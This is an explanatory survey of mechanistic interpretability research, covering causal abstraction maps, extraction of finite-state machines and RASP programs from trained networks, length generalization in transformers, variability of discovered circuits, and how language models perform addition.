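The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers use linear ones, on the assumption that networks store information along directions in activation space. This is plausible because layers do much of their computation by taking weighted sums of activations, so later layers can easily pick up information stored this way. A linear map also has little room to store answers; for example, a rotation of 16 activations has only 120 adjustable angles. In the experiments with Pythia, the accuracy of linear maps rose and fell roughly with the model's own performance, as we would hope of a map that describes the model without adding to it.

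But a linear map's capacity to store answers grows quickly with the size of the layer. A rotation of 1,024 activations has more than half a million angles. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

A linear map can also miss a variable that the network represents. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the vector in that direction. The same symbol at two positions therefore lies along the same line, so no rotation can separate the positions. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no similar case in a large pretrained language model.

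*Parasite Features* (2026) reports both kinds of failure. On tasks with more complex representations, rotations did not find the meaningful variables. More expressive linear maps could find more, but they also created false pathways by linking unrelated features. In one test, a map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have to choose the map case by case, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks.

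### Two inputs that are always equal

Even the simplest map can mislead if we consider too narrow a range of inputs. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model with two inputs, X₁ and X₂. The model copies X₁ to a middle variable and from there to the output, while X₂ has no effect on the output. Suppose we consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X₁ and X₂ are always equal.

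Now suppose an algorithm copies its single input to a middle variable and then to the output, and we match that input with X₂. On both inputs, all the algorithm's values agree with the model's. The outputs also agree if we set the middle variable by hand. So the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the model, even though X₂ doesn't cause the model's output. The mistake shows up on (1, 0), where the algorithm predicts 0 and the model outputs 1.

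One reader suggests in a reply that such an explanation should state its condition, here "x₁ = x₂". The post's author answers that the condition would make the predictions correct, but the explanation still wouldn't describe the mechanism well. Both points seem right. Changing X₂ alone would expose the error, but that amounts to running the model on (0, 1) or (1, 0), which the restriction excludes.

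Another reply applies Kripke's quus argument to mechanisms. If an algorithm matches a model on a finite set of inputs, it also matches a second model that behaves the same on that set but differently on one input outside it.

A limit on length creates coincidences of the same kind. On strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the number of symbols read always equals the smaller of that number and 1,000. A network might use either quantity, and an explanation that names the wrong one will pass every test on those strings. Stating the limit keeps the explanation's predictions correct, but it doesn't show which quantity the network uses.

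### More than one explanation at a time

According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. Some of this variety is harmless. For example, the hand-built pairs network matches the algorithm with both S₁ and S₂, a version with only S₁, a version with only S₂, and one with no middle variables. These four descriptions differ in how much they leave out, but they don't contradict one another.

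Alignment maps can also differ for a single network and a single algorithm, as Sun and Toneva note. Suppose that an activation u in a parity network is 0 when the count is even and 1 when it is odd, on every short string tested. One researcher reads u as "odd" when it is above 0.3, and another when it is above 0.7. Their maps agree on these strings, which therefore give no reason to prefer either. But if u drifts to 0.5 on longer strings, it will count as odd under the first map and even under the second. The right reading depends on how later parts of the network respond to 0.5, so a researcher needs to intervene with values that short strings never produce.

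### Matching at every length

Exact matches are rare in trained networks, so researchers usually settle for a high interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* defines this as an average, which requires a probability for each intervention. Over unbounded inputs, the probabilities cannot give every length the same positive weight, because infinitely many equal weights would add up to more than 1. Long strings must therefore count for very little in total. If strings of one symbol have weight 1/2, strings of two symbols 1/4, and so on, all strings longer than ten symbols together have weight 1/1,024. A network that fails on all of them can still score 99.9 per cent. Measuring the largest error instead of the average avoids this problem, but no finite sample of interventions can establish the largest error.

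The exact definition extends to unbounded inputs. *Causal Abstraction* gives a causal model of bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order until nothing changes. The model has infinitely many variables, one for every position on every pass, and those that a short list doesn't need take a blank value. A few formulas give the functions for all of them. Leaving out the individual comparisons, or merging all the passes so that only the sorted list remains, gives a simpler model that still matches the original for lists of any length.

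A recurrent network also repeats the same computation at each step, so we can use one map from its hidden states to the algorithm's states throughout. To show that a network carries out the two-state parity machine, we choose a map that reads each hidden state as "even" or "odd". We then check that the starting state reads "even", that the output follows the final reading, and that each symbol changes the reading as the machine's table requires, from every hidden state the network can reach. If these conditions hold, then by induction the network's output matches the machine's on every string. The freezing parity network carries out the machine only up to the thousandth symbol, because the last condition fails after that.

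## Can one program for all lengths be read out of a trained network?

To check whether a network carries out the two-state parity machine, we must already know that machine. We do know it, but a network may have found a method that nobody thought of. Researchers then have to extract the machine from the network itself.

### Finite-state machines from recurrent networks

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to extract programs that work on inputs of any length from trained recurrent networks. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the network on many strings and record its hidden state after every symbol. They group similar hidden states into clusters and treat each cluster as one state of a finite-state machine. They then record which cluster follows which on each symbol, and simplify the resulting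 machine.

The oldest way to form clusters is to cut the range of each activation into equal parts. With one cut at 0.5, the hidden state (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0). Three activations give at most 8 clusters, but 100 activations give up to 2¹⁰⁰. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), no known method determines how finely to cut. Coarse cuts put strings that need different treatment into the same cluster, and fine cuts can produce an enormous machine. Researchers therefore try several settings, and one network can yield different machines that all fit the training strings.

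In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that a machine extracted from a network may reflect the observer's choices more than the network. One example is a small recurrent network that outputs A or B depending on the sign of one activation. Kolen started it from a thousand hidden states, all within 0.01 of the same point. After ten steps they all gave A, but after 17 steps some gave A and others B. In a network like this, even a tiny cluster of states eventually splits. The extracted machine's transitions then seem random, although the network is deterministic.

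Another example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer notes at regular intervals whether the dot is on the left or the right, which gives runs of "right" and "left" of almost equal length. If we collect such records from wheels of every speed, the runs can be arbitrarily long, and no finite-state machine can check that they match. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the records require an even more powerful kind of machine, although the wheels are the same. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, conclude that neither the number of states nor the class of machine is an objective property of a physical system.

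This is a serious objection to any method that only records where the hidden states go. It has less force if we also require that, on a given symbol, every hidden state in one region moves into the same next region, because most ways of dividing up the hidden states fail that test. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, offered a theory of when extraction makes sense. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* summarises its main result, which is that if a recurrent network robustly computes like a finite-state machine, its hidden states must fall into separate, closed regions. The original proof of a related claim, that noise limits recurrent networks to finite-state computations, had an error, which Casey addressed in *Correction to Proof*. So a noise-tolerant network of this kind does contain regions that don't depend on how an observer divides up its hidden states. But a finite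 set of recorded hidden states may not show where those regions end, or whether longer strings lead out of them.

### Programs for transformers

A transformer doesn't pass a single hidden state from symbol to symbol, so a finite-state machine is an awkward description of how it works. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed RASP as a more natural description. Its "select" operation decides, yes or no, whether each position draws on each other position or itself. Its "aggregate" operation averages the values at the selected positions, much as attention does. A third kind of operation transforms the values at each position separately, like the small network in each transformer layer.

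This three-line C-RASP program, which only counts and compares, decides at each position i in a string of 0s and 1s whether most of the symbols so far are 1s:

1. ones(i) = the number of 1s up to position i
2. zeros(i) = the number of 0s up to position i
3. answer(i) = "yes" if ones(i) > zeros(i), otherwise "no"

At the end of 1011, the program has counted three 1s and one 0, so the answer is "yes". The program does not use the length of the string, so it gives an answer for every string. A transformer can do much the same by attending equally to every position, which gives it the fractions of 1s and 0s, and then comparing them.

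In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2024), Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers trained on short inputs are likely to succeed on longer ones exactly when a simple program can solve the task in RASP-L, a version of RASP that restricts the use of positions. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Huang, Yang and colleagues point out that nobody had proved this conjecture, and that RASP-L had no complete definition, which made it hard to show that no simple RASP-L program solves a given task.

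A version of the conjecture has been proved for an idealised learner. For each n, this learner chooses a transformer with a window of n symbols that gives the right output on every input of up to n/2 symbols, favouring simple ones with few layers, small parameters and little attention between distant positions. Suppose a single idealised transformer can give the right output at every length, using positions only in ways that repeat periodically or depend on the distance between nearby positions. Then, once n is large enough, every transformer the learner chooses is right on all inputs of up to n symbols. This is because favouring simple transformers leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms to choose from, and long enough inputs rule out the wrong ones.

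Huang, Yang and colleagues use an extended C-RASP to show that many familiar tasks meet this condition. But the theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be, and ordinary training doesn't use their measure of simplicity. The theorem also leaves open whether any particular trained network follows a short program.

### Turning parameters into a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs directly from trained transformers. Decompiling means turning finished software back into readable code. Their method first translates the whole transformer into a program, then removes as much of that program as it can.

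The program is written in D-RASP, a dialect that uses the same softmax attention as a transformer, so its select operation gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no. The program starts with two variables. "Token" records the symbol at each position, and "pos" records the position as a list of T numbers, all 0 except for a single 1, where T is the largest number of positions the network can handle.

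A transformer begins by adding a code for the symbol to a code for the position. To calculate an attention score, it multiplies the sum at the position that needs information (the query) by the sum at a position that might supply it (the key), using trained parameters. We can multiply this out:

(token + pos) × (token + pos) = token × token + token × pos + pos × token + pos × pos

Each of the four terms becomes a select operation with its own table of numbers, calculated from the parameters. The table for pos × pos, for example, has a row for every query position and a column for every key position. Later layers work the same way but have more variables, because information can reach them by more routes.

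Layer normalization complicates this because GPT-2 and similar transformers rescale each position's list of activations before each calculation, by an amount that depends on the whole list. The contributions of different variables therefore no longer simply add up. To handle this, Huang and colleagues assume they can replace the rescaling with multiplication by fixed numbers. They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same outputs as the transformer, though in practice they accept a small change.

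The exact program is usually far too long to read. For a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer, the translation multiplies the number of variables by ten at each layer, from 2 to 20,000. Each head also needs a select operation for every pair of variables available to it, which brings the full program to 16,201,616 lines.

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues train a gate for each connection in the network. A closed gate replaces the connection's signal with a constant that doesn't depend on the input. The training rewards closing gates and penalises changing the network's output. The researchers prune in stages, so they never have to write out the full program. They repeat the process with different penalties and keep the shortest program whose "match accuracy" is at least 90 per cent. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program makes the same predictions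 as the network at every position that counts.

Finally, they try to replace the remaining tables with simple patterns from a library, such as "key equals query" or "key equals query minus one". They also try to replace the small network in each layer with operations such as "keep only the largest value". Across the published programs, these library patterns and operations replaced 34 per cent of the select operations and 19 per cent of the small networks. The researchers interpreted the rest by examining the tables or samples of their inputs and outputs.

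One of the tasks was to find the most frequent letter in a string. The program with over 16 million lines shrank to three lines: calculate each letter's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and choose the letter with the highest score. The program for a one-layer transformer trained on the same task started with 56 lines and ended up equivalent to this one.

### A program that copies

In the "unique copy" task, the transformer reads a list of different numbers and a separator, then has to write the list again. The extracted program works like this:

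1. From each position, select the position just before it ("key equals query minus one").
2. Store the symbol found there.
3. Select the position whose stored symbol equals the current symbol ("key equals query").
4. Retrieve that position's own symbol.
5. Use it as the prediction for the next symbol.
6. Add a constant that favours stopping when there is nothing else to output.

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9, and the transformer has just written 14 and 23. The position that holds 6 has 23 stored as its previous symbol, so step 3 selects that position and the transformer writes 6 next. The program handles the separator as a special case so that the copy starts with 14.

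Interpretability researchers had already found attention heads that work this way in language models, and called them induction heads. Huang and colleagues obtained the whole procedure automatically, and it matched the transformer on 94 per cent of inputs. The procedure also helps explain why repeated symbols cause difficulty. If 23 occurred twice in the list, step 3 would select two positions, and step 4 would mix their symbols.

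A related task allowed repeated symbols but no repeated pairs of neighbouring symbols. After 3,300 training steps, the transformer looked for the current symbol and the previous one separately and added the scores. Later in training, it combined three neighbouring symbols into a single variable instead. It was almost always right at both stages, so its outputs hardly changed even though its algorithm did.

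### A program that checks brackets

Another task uses strings of opening brackets (a) and closing brackets (b), with at most four brackets open at once. After each symbol, the transformer must output every symbol that could come next, including an end mark if the string could stop there.

The program has four lines. It calculates the shares of a, b and the start mark in the string so far, passes them through a small trained network, uses the results as scores, and allows every symbol with a positive score. By sampling inputs and outputs of the small network, Huang and colleagues found that it followed three conditions:

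- a is allowed if (number of a's − number of b's) is less than 4 × (number of start marks)
- b is allowed if there are more a's than b's
- the end mark is allowed if there are equally many a's and b's

The start mark occurs exactly once, so its share shows how much one symbol is worth in a string of this length:

| String so far | Share of start mark | Share of a | Share of b | Open brackets | Allowed next |
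|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a, end |
| aab | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1 | a, b |
| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | b |
| aabb | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | a, end |

Programs for two other depth limits, 2 and 12, were more complicated because attention gave a and b different weights, which later steps had to correct. The program for the limit of 2 was still right on every string tested. But if its correction were 0.5 per cent off, the error in a balanced string of 150 symbols, with 75 pairs of brackets, would be 0.375 of a bracket, too small for the program to confuse a balanced string with an unbalanced one. At 1,000 symbols, the error would be 2.5 brackets. Huang and colleagues note that earlier work linked such unequal weights to possible failures on very long strings.

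### Which networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained transformers with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They tried 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, like the brackets. For each one they looked for the settings that gave the best length generalization:

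| | Generalized to longer inputs | Programs extracted from these | Did not generalize | Programs extracted from these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which transformers did not generalize were parity, binary addition and copying with repeated symbols. Transformers trained on the same task could also differ. One two-layer transformer trained to reverse lists was 99.2 per cent accurate on lists of 101 to 150 symbols, and it yielded a program. Another two-layer transformer, with more heads, was perfect on the short lists but always wrong at those lengths, and it yielded no program.

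This is good evidence that length generalization and short programs are connected, but the connection isn't exact. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten more transformers that differed only in their random starting point. On a task that interleaves three strings, two transformers yielded programs although none of the ten generalized. When pairs of neighbouring symbols were unique, all ten generalized but only seven yielded programs. A program can also match a transformer that gives wrong answers, because the test compares the program's output with the transformer's, not with the correct answers.

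### How a table becomes a rule

The copying program seems to apply to lists of any length because the method replaces a table with a general rule near the end. In the exact translation, step 1 uses a table of attention scores for pairs of positions. If the transformer has 150 positions, the table has 150 × 150 = 22,500 entries and none for position 151. The rule "key equals query minus one" fits the pattern in the table and also covers position 151 and every position after it.

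The transformer has no code for positions beyond its last, so it has no behaviour there for the formula to describe. "Key equals query minus one up to position 150, and minus two after that" would fit the table equally well. Kripke's sceptic raises a similar problem about the rules people follow, but here no hidden fact could settle which formula is right, because the parameters that would settle it don't exist. The simpler formula is a reasonable prediction of what we would get if we trained the same kind of transformer with more positions. It depends only on the distance between nearby positions, as the theorem about the idealised learner requires. But the theorem assumes that transformers use positions this way, and a particular network might not do so on new positions.

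The replacement also changes the sizes of the scores. Huang and colleagues multiply the patterns in their library by 10,000, so that attention goes almost entirely to the selected position. They point out that the trained scores are often large too. But as we saw earlier, a position whose score leads by 10 gets less than half the attention once there are more than about 22,000 positions. With a lead of 10,000, this would happen only if the number of positions had more than 4,000 digits. The simplified program therefore avoids one of the main reasons a real transformer might fail on long inputs.

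For the copying task, longer lists would also need new symbols, because the numbers in a list must all be different and the vocabulary contains only about 150. Sorting, counting and copying backwards use a similar vocabulary. The unique-pairs task has 16 symbols and therefore 256 possible pairs, which limits its lists to 257 symbols. So five of the eight successful algorithmic tasks have only finitely many possible inputs. The other three, which all involve finding the most frequent symbol, allow strings of any length, as do almost all formal languages of this kind.

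Some programs don't use positions. In one formal language, each string consists of one or more a's, then b's, c's, d's and e's, in that order. The program for it has two lines, which look up the current symbol in a small table of what may follow it and allow those symbols. The table covers every case at any length, so extending the program from short strings to long ones requires no guess about new positions. Huang and colleagues also prove that D-RASP programs without positions compute the same functions as C-RASP, provided that the D-RASP programs round their values to a fixed precision and their parameters take a certain form. One could then try to prove that the C-RASP program is correct at every length.

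A program that doesn't use positions can still be unreliable. The bracket program uses none, but it relies on the small trained network in its second line. In a long string with at most four open brackets, the share of the start mark is close to zero and the shares of a and b are close to one half, whether or not the string is balanced. The end mark's score has to be positive for balanced strings and negative for the others. A small change in the network's input makes only a small change in its output, so the score can have the right sign at every length only if the output is exactly zero when the three shares are exactly 0, ½ and ½. If training left the output at 0.001 instead, the program would be wrong on all sufficiently long unbalanced strings of this kind, and at −0.001 it would be wrong on all sufficiently long balanced ones.

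The three conditions about brackets are correct at every length, but the trained network they summarise almost certainly isn't. The conditions still explain the network's behaviour well on the strings sampled. To extend the explanation beyond those strings, a researcher would have to measure the network's output at that limiting point and use it to estimate the length at which the conditions stop describing the network.

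### What agreement up to length 150 supports

The transformers saw no inputs longer than 50 symbols in training, so their success at 150 is evidence that they generalize. It is weaker evidence for the programs, because Huang and colleagues chose the gates, constants and patterns using inputs of up to 150 symbols, then measured the match over the same range. The programs therefore haven't been tested at lengths outside the range used to fit them. A better test would be to build a program from inputs of up to 100 symbols and compare it with the transformer on longer ones, without further adjustment.

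The 90 per cent threshold is strict in that a single different prediction counts as a failure for the whole input, but it applies to an average over all lengths. For most tasks, the inputs were spread evenly from the shortest to 150 symbols, so a program could disagree with its transformer on every input longer than 135 symbols and still pass. Separate scores for each length would reveal this. Replacing the tables with simple patterns made the programs easier to read but sometimes less faithful. In two cases, it took the final program below the threshold, from 92 to 80 per cent for one of the interleaving programs and from 94 to 86 per cent for one of the counting programs.

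This method does have an important advantage over a flexible alignment map, because it derives its initial variables and tables from the transformer's own parameters. A researcher therefore can't use it to match an arbitrary algorithm to an untrained network. Pruning then tests which parts matter by interfering with them. The researchers do fit constants and sometimes retrain the small networks, so the explanation involves some training, but they start from an account of the transformer that is exact apart from the change to layer normalization.

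Considering a narrower range of input lengths can make a program easier to find but less useful. Six of the transformers were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but much worse on longer ones. Huang and colleagues found no program for any of the six over the full range, but they found programs for three when they considered only inputs of up to 50 symbols. These programs described the transformers well within that range but could not explain why they failed on longer inputs, because layer normalization began to matter there.

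### When no program comes out

When the method finds no program, Huang and colleagues usually take this to mean that the transformer has no short program to find, not that the method failed. That is plausible for transformers that can't handle longer inputs. Pruning these transformers usually had little success even when the researchers kept the original layer normalization, which suggests that the computation really was tangled.

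But five transformers that generalized on formal languages didn't yield programs either. One of them checked brackets with at most three open at once, and was right on every string tested. The same method produced programs when the limit was two, four or twelve, so it would be surprising if three required a completely different kind of algorithm. The transformer for three didn't meet the assumption about layer normalization. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a short program for this reason, or because it can't split up the small networks, though they think this is uncommon.

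Another of the five was right on every string tested, perhaps for a different reason. The language consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Earlier theoretical work predicts that no C-RASP program can recognise it, and other researchers have found that transformers struggle to learn it perfectly. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings may have been too easy, since they didn't look for difficult cases. If so, the perfect score on strings of up to 150 symbols was misleading, and the failure to find a program was better evidence of what the network had learned.

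We can't tell from the method's failure which of these two cases applies. We also can't count every failure as evidence that no program exists, because then no failure could count against the conjecture. A transformer would be a much clearer counterexample if it generalized reliably on hard tests and someone could prove that no short program for it was possible.

### Transformers designed to be readable

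An alternative is to design transformers so that a program is easy to read from them. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman and colleagues, 2023) did this, and *Weights to Code* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) developed a "Discrete Transformer" for the same purpose. Huang and colleagues describe such designs as using features like discrete values and attention weights, and say they can keep the outputs of different heads separate instead of adding them together. If attention is restricted to a single position, it can't spread out as the input grows. But the researcher still has to find out whether the network selects that position by a rule that applies to new positions or from a table that covers a limited number of them.

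The idea also has a precedent in recurrent networks. Kolen discusses one design from the early 1990s that replaced gradual activations with a step function, and another that sorted its hidden states into clusters during training. Kolen objected that good algorithms for learning finite-state machines from examples already existed, so there was little need to train a network first. For people who only want a program, it doesn't matter whether the program describes the network correctly, because they can then discard the network. But a readable transformer trained on the same task as an ordinary one may use a different algorithm, so we can't use its program to predict how the ordinary one will behave on longer inputs.

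## Do mechanisms found on tested inputs also operate on new ones?

However researchers find a mechanism, they find it on particular inputs. To learn whether it explains others too, they can change the inputs and look inside the same network again. Three things can happen:

- The same parts do the same job, so the explanation still holds.
- Different parts produce the right outputs. The network still follows the rule, but the explanation no longer describes how.
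- The outputs go wrong, and the researchers have to work out which part failed.

### Following a chain of relations

A looped transformer runs the same few layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on a longer input. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studies small looped transformers that follow chains of relations. Each input is a starting entity and a list of relations, like "Ana, boss, neighbour, sister", and the answer is the entity at the end of the chain, here the sister of the neighbour of Ana's boss. Training inputs had at most 12 tokens (the entity and up to 11 relations), and the networks received feedback only on the final answer.

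In one of the two designs, the network makes one pass through its three layers for each token and gives its answer at a marker after the last relation. Liang and colleagues found that the marker's activations held the entity reached so far. On each pass, attention from the marker moved to the next relation, and the network combined that relation with the stored entity to get the next entity. On inputs of 15 tokens, they could read the right entity from the marker after every pass.

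They then intervened on inputs of 20 tokens, first replacing the marker's activations with those from another input so that the marker held a different entity. If their account is right, the network should apply its own next relation to the substituted entity. It did so in 100 per cent of cases at the fifth relation, 93.8 per cent at the eleventh and 95.2 per cent at the fourteenth, a position that never occurred in training.

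Another intervention tested how the network selects the next relation. A relation's activations change after the network has used it. When the network needed the fourteenth relation, the researchers overwrote that relation's activations with the ones it would have two passes later. The marker stopped attending to it, and accuracy at that step fell from 93.8 to 9.4 per cent. The researchers had measured the average difference between activations before and after use at relations 5 to 11, all within the training range. When they added this difference to the overwritten activations, accuracy returned to 93.8 per cent. A random change of the same size left accuracy at 9.4 per cent.

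This is strong evidence that the same parts work at positions that did not appear in training. It is weaker evidence that they work on new chains, because the researchers measured the difference on the same 64 chains they used for the test.

### Why the chain breaks

The network's final answers were right on 100 per cent of inputs with 12 tokens, 70.3 per cent with 20 and 1.6 per cent with 30. On inputs of 30 tokens, the first mistake came on average around the eighth pass, well within the number of steps used in training, which suggests that the failures were not simply caused by running for too many steps.

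Liang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the marker. They compared pairs of inputs that began with the same 19 relations, but one input in each pair had ten more. Earlier positions can't attend to later ones, so the activations of the shared relations were identical in both runs, and the extra ten could affect only the marker. At relations 12 to 19, the network found the right next entity 5.5 per cent of the time in the longer run. When they replaced the marker's activations with those from the shorter run, accuracy rose to 83.6 per cent, almost the same as in the shorter run.

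The copying head in our earlier example failed because too many positions competed for its attention, but the problem here was slightly different. After the replacement, the ten extra relations were still there, yet one head's attention to the right relation rose from 0.06 to 0.43. The extra relations must therefore have interfered on earlier passes, by altering what the marker stored.

The signal that separates used from unused relations also weakened along the chain, from 28.0 at the eleventh relation to 9.1 at the twenty-third, in activation units. The network rarely recovered from a mistake. Of 64 runs with 20 tokens, 21 went wrong at an intermediate step that was followed by at least one more. None of the 21 recovered permanently, and only one ended with the right answer.

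The account of the marker and its moving attention is right about the parts at 12 and 20 tokens, and it still describes the procedure that the network carries out imperfectly at 30. But predicting where the answers go wrong also requires measurements of how the marker's state deteriorates.

The other design has no such marker. Each intermediate entity appears at the position of the relation that produced it, and the computation moves along the input. Liang and colleagues found that an entity can remain readable from the activations after the network can no longer use it. Five passes after the network had computed an entity, they could still read it correctly 96.9 per cent of the time. But when they copied those older activations to a later position, the average probability of the correct next entity was only 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a fresh copy. Adding the average difference between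 fresh and old copies raised the probability to 0.698. A researcher who had only read out the entity would have wrongly concluded that the network could still use it.

### Right answers without the steps

Looped transformers can also give right answers on longer inputs without following the expected steps. In another task, the network starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by the next number in the input, adds 1 and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 50, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 3 and 8 into 31. A network that confused 3 with 8 before that step would still get the right answer.

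Liang and colleagues trained networks with eight different moduli. The design with the marker succeeded on longer inputs for all five composite moduli, but for only one of the three primes, 11. With a prime modulus, the network cannot merge values as it can with a composite one, so it has to keep every value distinct. With a modulus of 50, the network handled longer inputs even though the researchers could barely detect the expected intermediate values until the last few steps.

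The network may have been tracking something coarser than the full value. It could also have stored the values in a form that the researchers missed, since they looked only for values that the network's output layer could read. Either way, an explanation that listed the textbook steps would match the network's answers, but the researchers wouldn't have shown that the network follows those steps.

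### When two searches find different circuits

Researchers used to speak of *the* circuit for a task in a language model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recounts how they became more cautious. In 2023, Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. The following year, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed that it could fail systematically on ordinary inputs. Franco and colleagues later traced circuits one prompt at a time in three models and found that different templates, such as those that reorder the names, led to different families of circuits.

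A new template changes several things at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the task fixed and changes only how common the words are. The model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should produce the target. The researchers ran three searches on each of five Pythia models for each of four ranges of word frequency and a mixed control, which gave them 75 circuits. Each search removed the connections that made little difference to the model's output.

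The circuits for rare and common words differed, but circuits from repeated searches with equally common words also differed from each other. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three searches. The paper attributes this to redundancy. If either of two connections is enough, the search can remove either one, and small differences between the inputs determine which one remains.

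To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one, such as the condition with rare words. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent as much as in the condition where they were found, whereas specialised connections should help mainly with the words they were found on. In the four larger models, the researchers also copied activations from a run with rare words into a run with common ones. The output followed the copied activations at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as when both runs used equally common words.

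These tests would mean little if they could never detect two different mechanisms. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy from the prompt, and after another, it had to answer from a memorised table. In six of the transformers, disabling the attention heads after the first layer spoiled only the copying, while disabling the small networks in the same layers spoiled only the table. The search gave very different results for them:

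| | Overlap between circuits, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Benefit of one condition's connections in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, five Pythia models | 0.385 to 0.795 | 0.366 to 0.763 | 81% to 97% |
| Two rules, six small transformers | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

(Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number found in either.)

This is good evidence that the Pythia models copy rare and common words in the same way. But the method treats each attention head as a single unit and doesn't distinguish between positions in the input, so it could miss a difference within a head or between positions. With this method, it is also hard to tell whether a network has several complete routes or one route that the search can trim in several ways.

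The paper also includes a small test of length. The researchers removed the ten words in the middle, which shortened the input from 21 tokens to 11, and searched for a circuit in one of the smaller models:

| | Accuracy on 11 tokens | Accuracy on 21 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found on 11 tokens | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit found on 21 tokens | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Whole model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

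Each circuit does nearly as well on the other length as on its own, which the paper treats as another case of broad transfer. But the whole model does better on the longer inputs, and the circuit found on short ones does not, so that circuit recovers about 94 per cent of the model's accuracy at 11 tokens and 81 per cent at 21. It is therefore missing some of what the model does on longer inputs. Claims about unbounded inputs depend on this direction of transfer, from shorter inputs to longer ones.

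A circuit can seem to work on new inputs because the test restores most of the network. Many studies keep every connection that leaves a selected component, including those the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this more lenient test raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

Friedman and other colleagues described a related problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained transformers on brackets and code completion, then simplified the activations, for instance by keeping only a few main directions or grouping similar activations together. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar inputs but less well on new ones. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled, and sometimes the reverse happened. The extracted programs in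 the previous section could also match a network on familiar inputs but differ from it on new ones.

### Rules of thumb for small sums

Addition applies to all numbers, so we can ask whether a language model's mechanism for it does too. The models that Barman and colleagues fine-tuned mostly got sums wrong when the numbers were longer than those in training. Studies of the internals of models that add small numbers suggest some reasons.

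In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, including two versions of Llama 3. Most of their experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version, in which each number up to 1,000 is a single token. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce the right answers. A neuron here is a single activation inside the small network in each layer. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron raised the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. Others responded to the remainder of a number after some division, or to a pattern in its digits. Each neuron raises the scores of many answers, and their combined effect is greatest for the right one, 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and contrast it with both a general algorithm and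 a memorised list of sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a more orderly account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that models represent a number a by its size and by a point on each of several circles, at the angle 2πa/T for periods T such as 10 and 100. All numbers with the same last digit share a point on the circle with period 10. The size and a circle together trace out a helix. According to *Close enough?* (2026), the model manipulates the helices for a and b to construct one for a + b, much as the clock networks did for modular addition.

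In the same year, Lindsey and colleagues traced two parallel paths through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and the other computes its last digit, 5. If the estimate is 92, the answer must be 95, because 85, the next closest number ending in 5, is further away.

These accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 is a heuristic, and its response also repeats with period 10, like a point on one of the circles. Neurons that respond to a range of answers give the answer's approximate size. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found all these types in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

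They also gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found that the formats shared a small set of important neurons. They then took calculations that the largest model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected over 97 per cent of the errors, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

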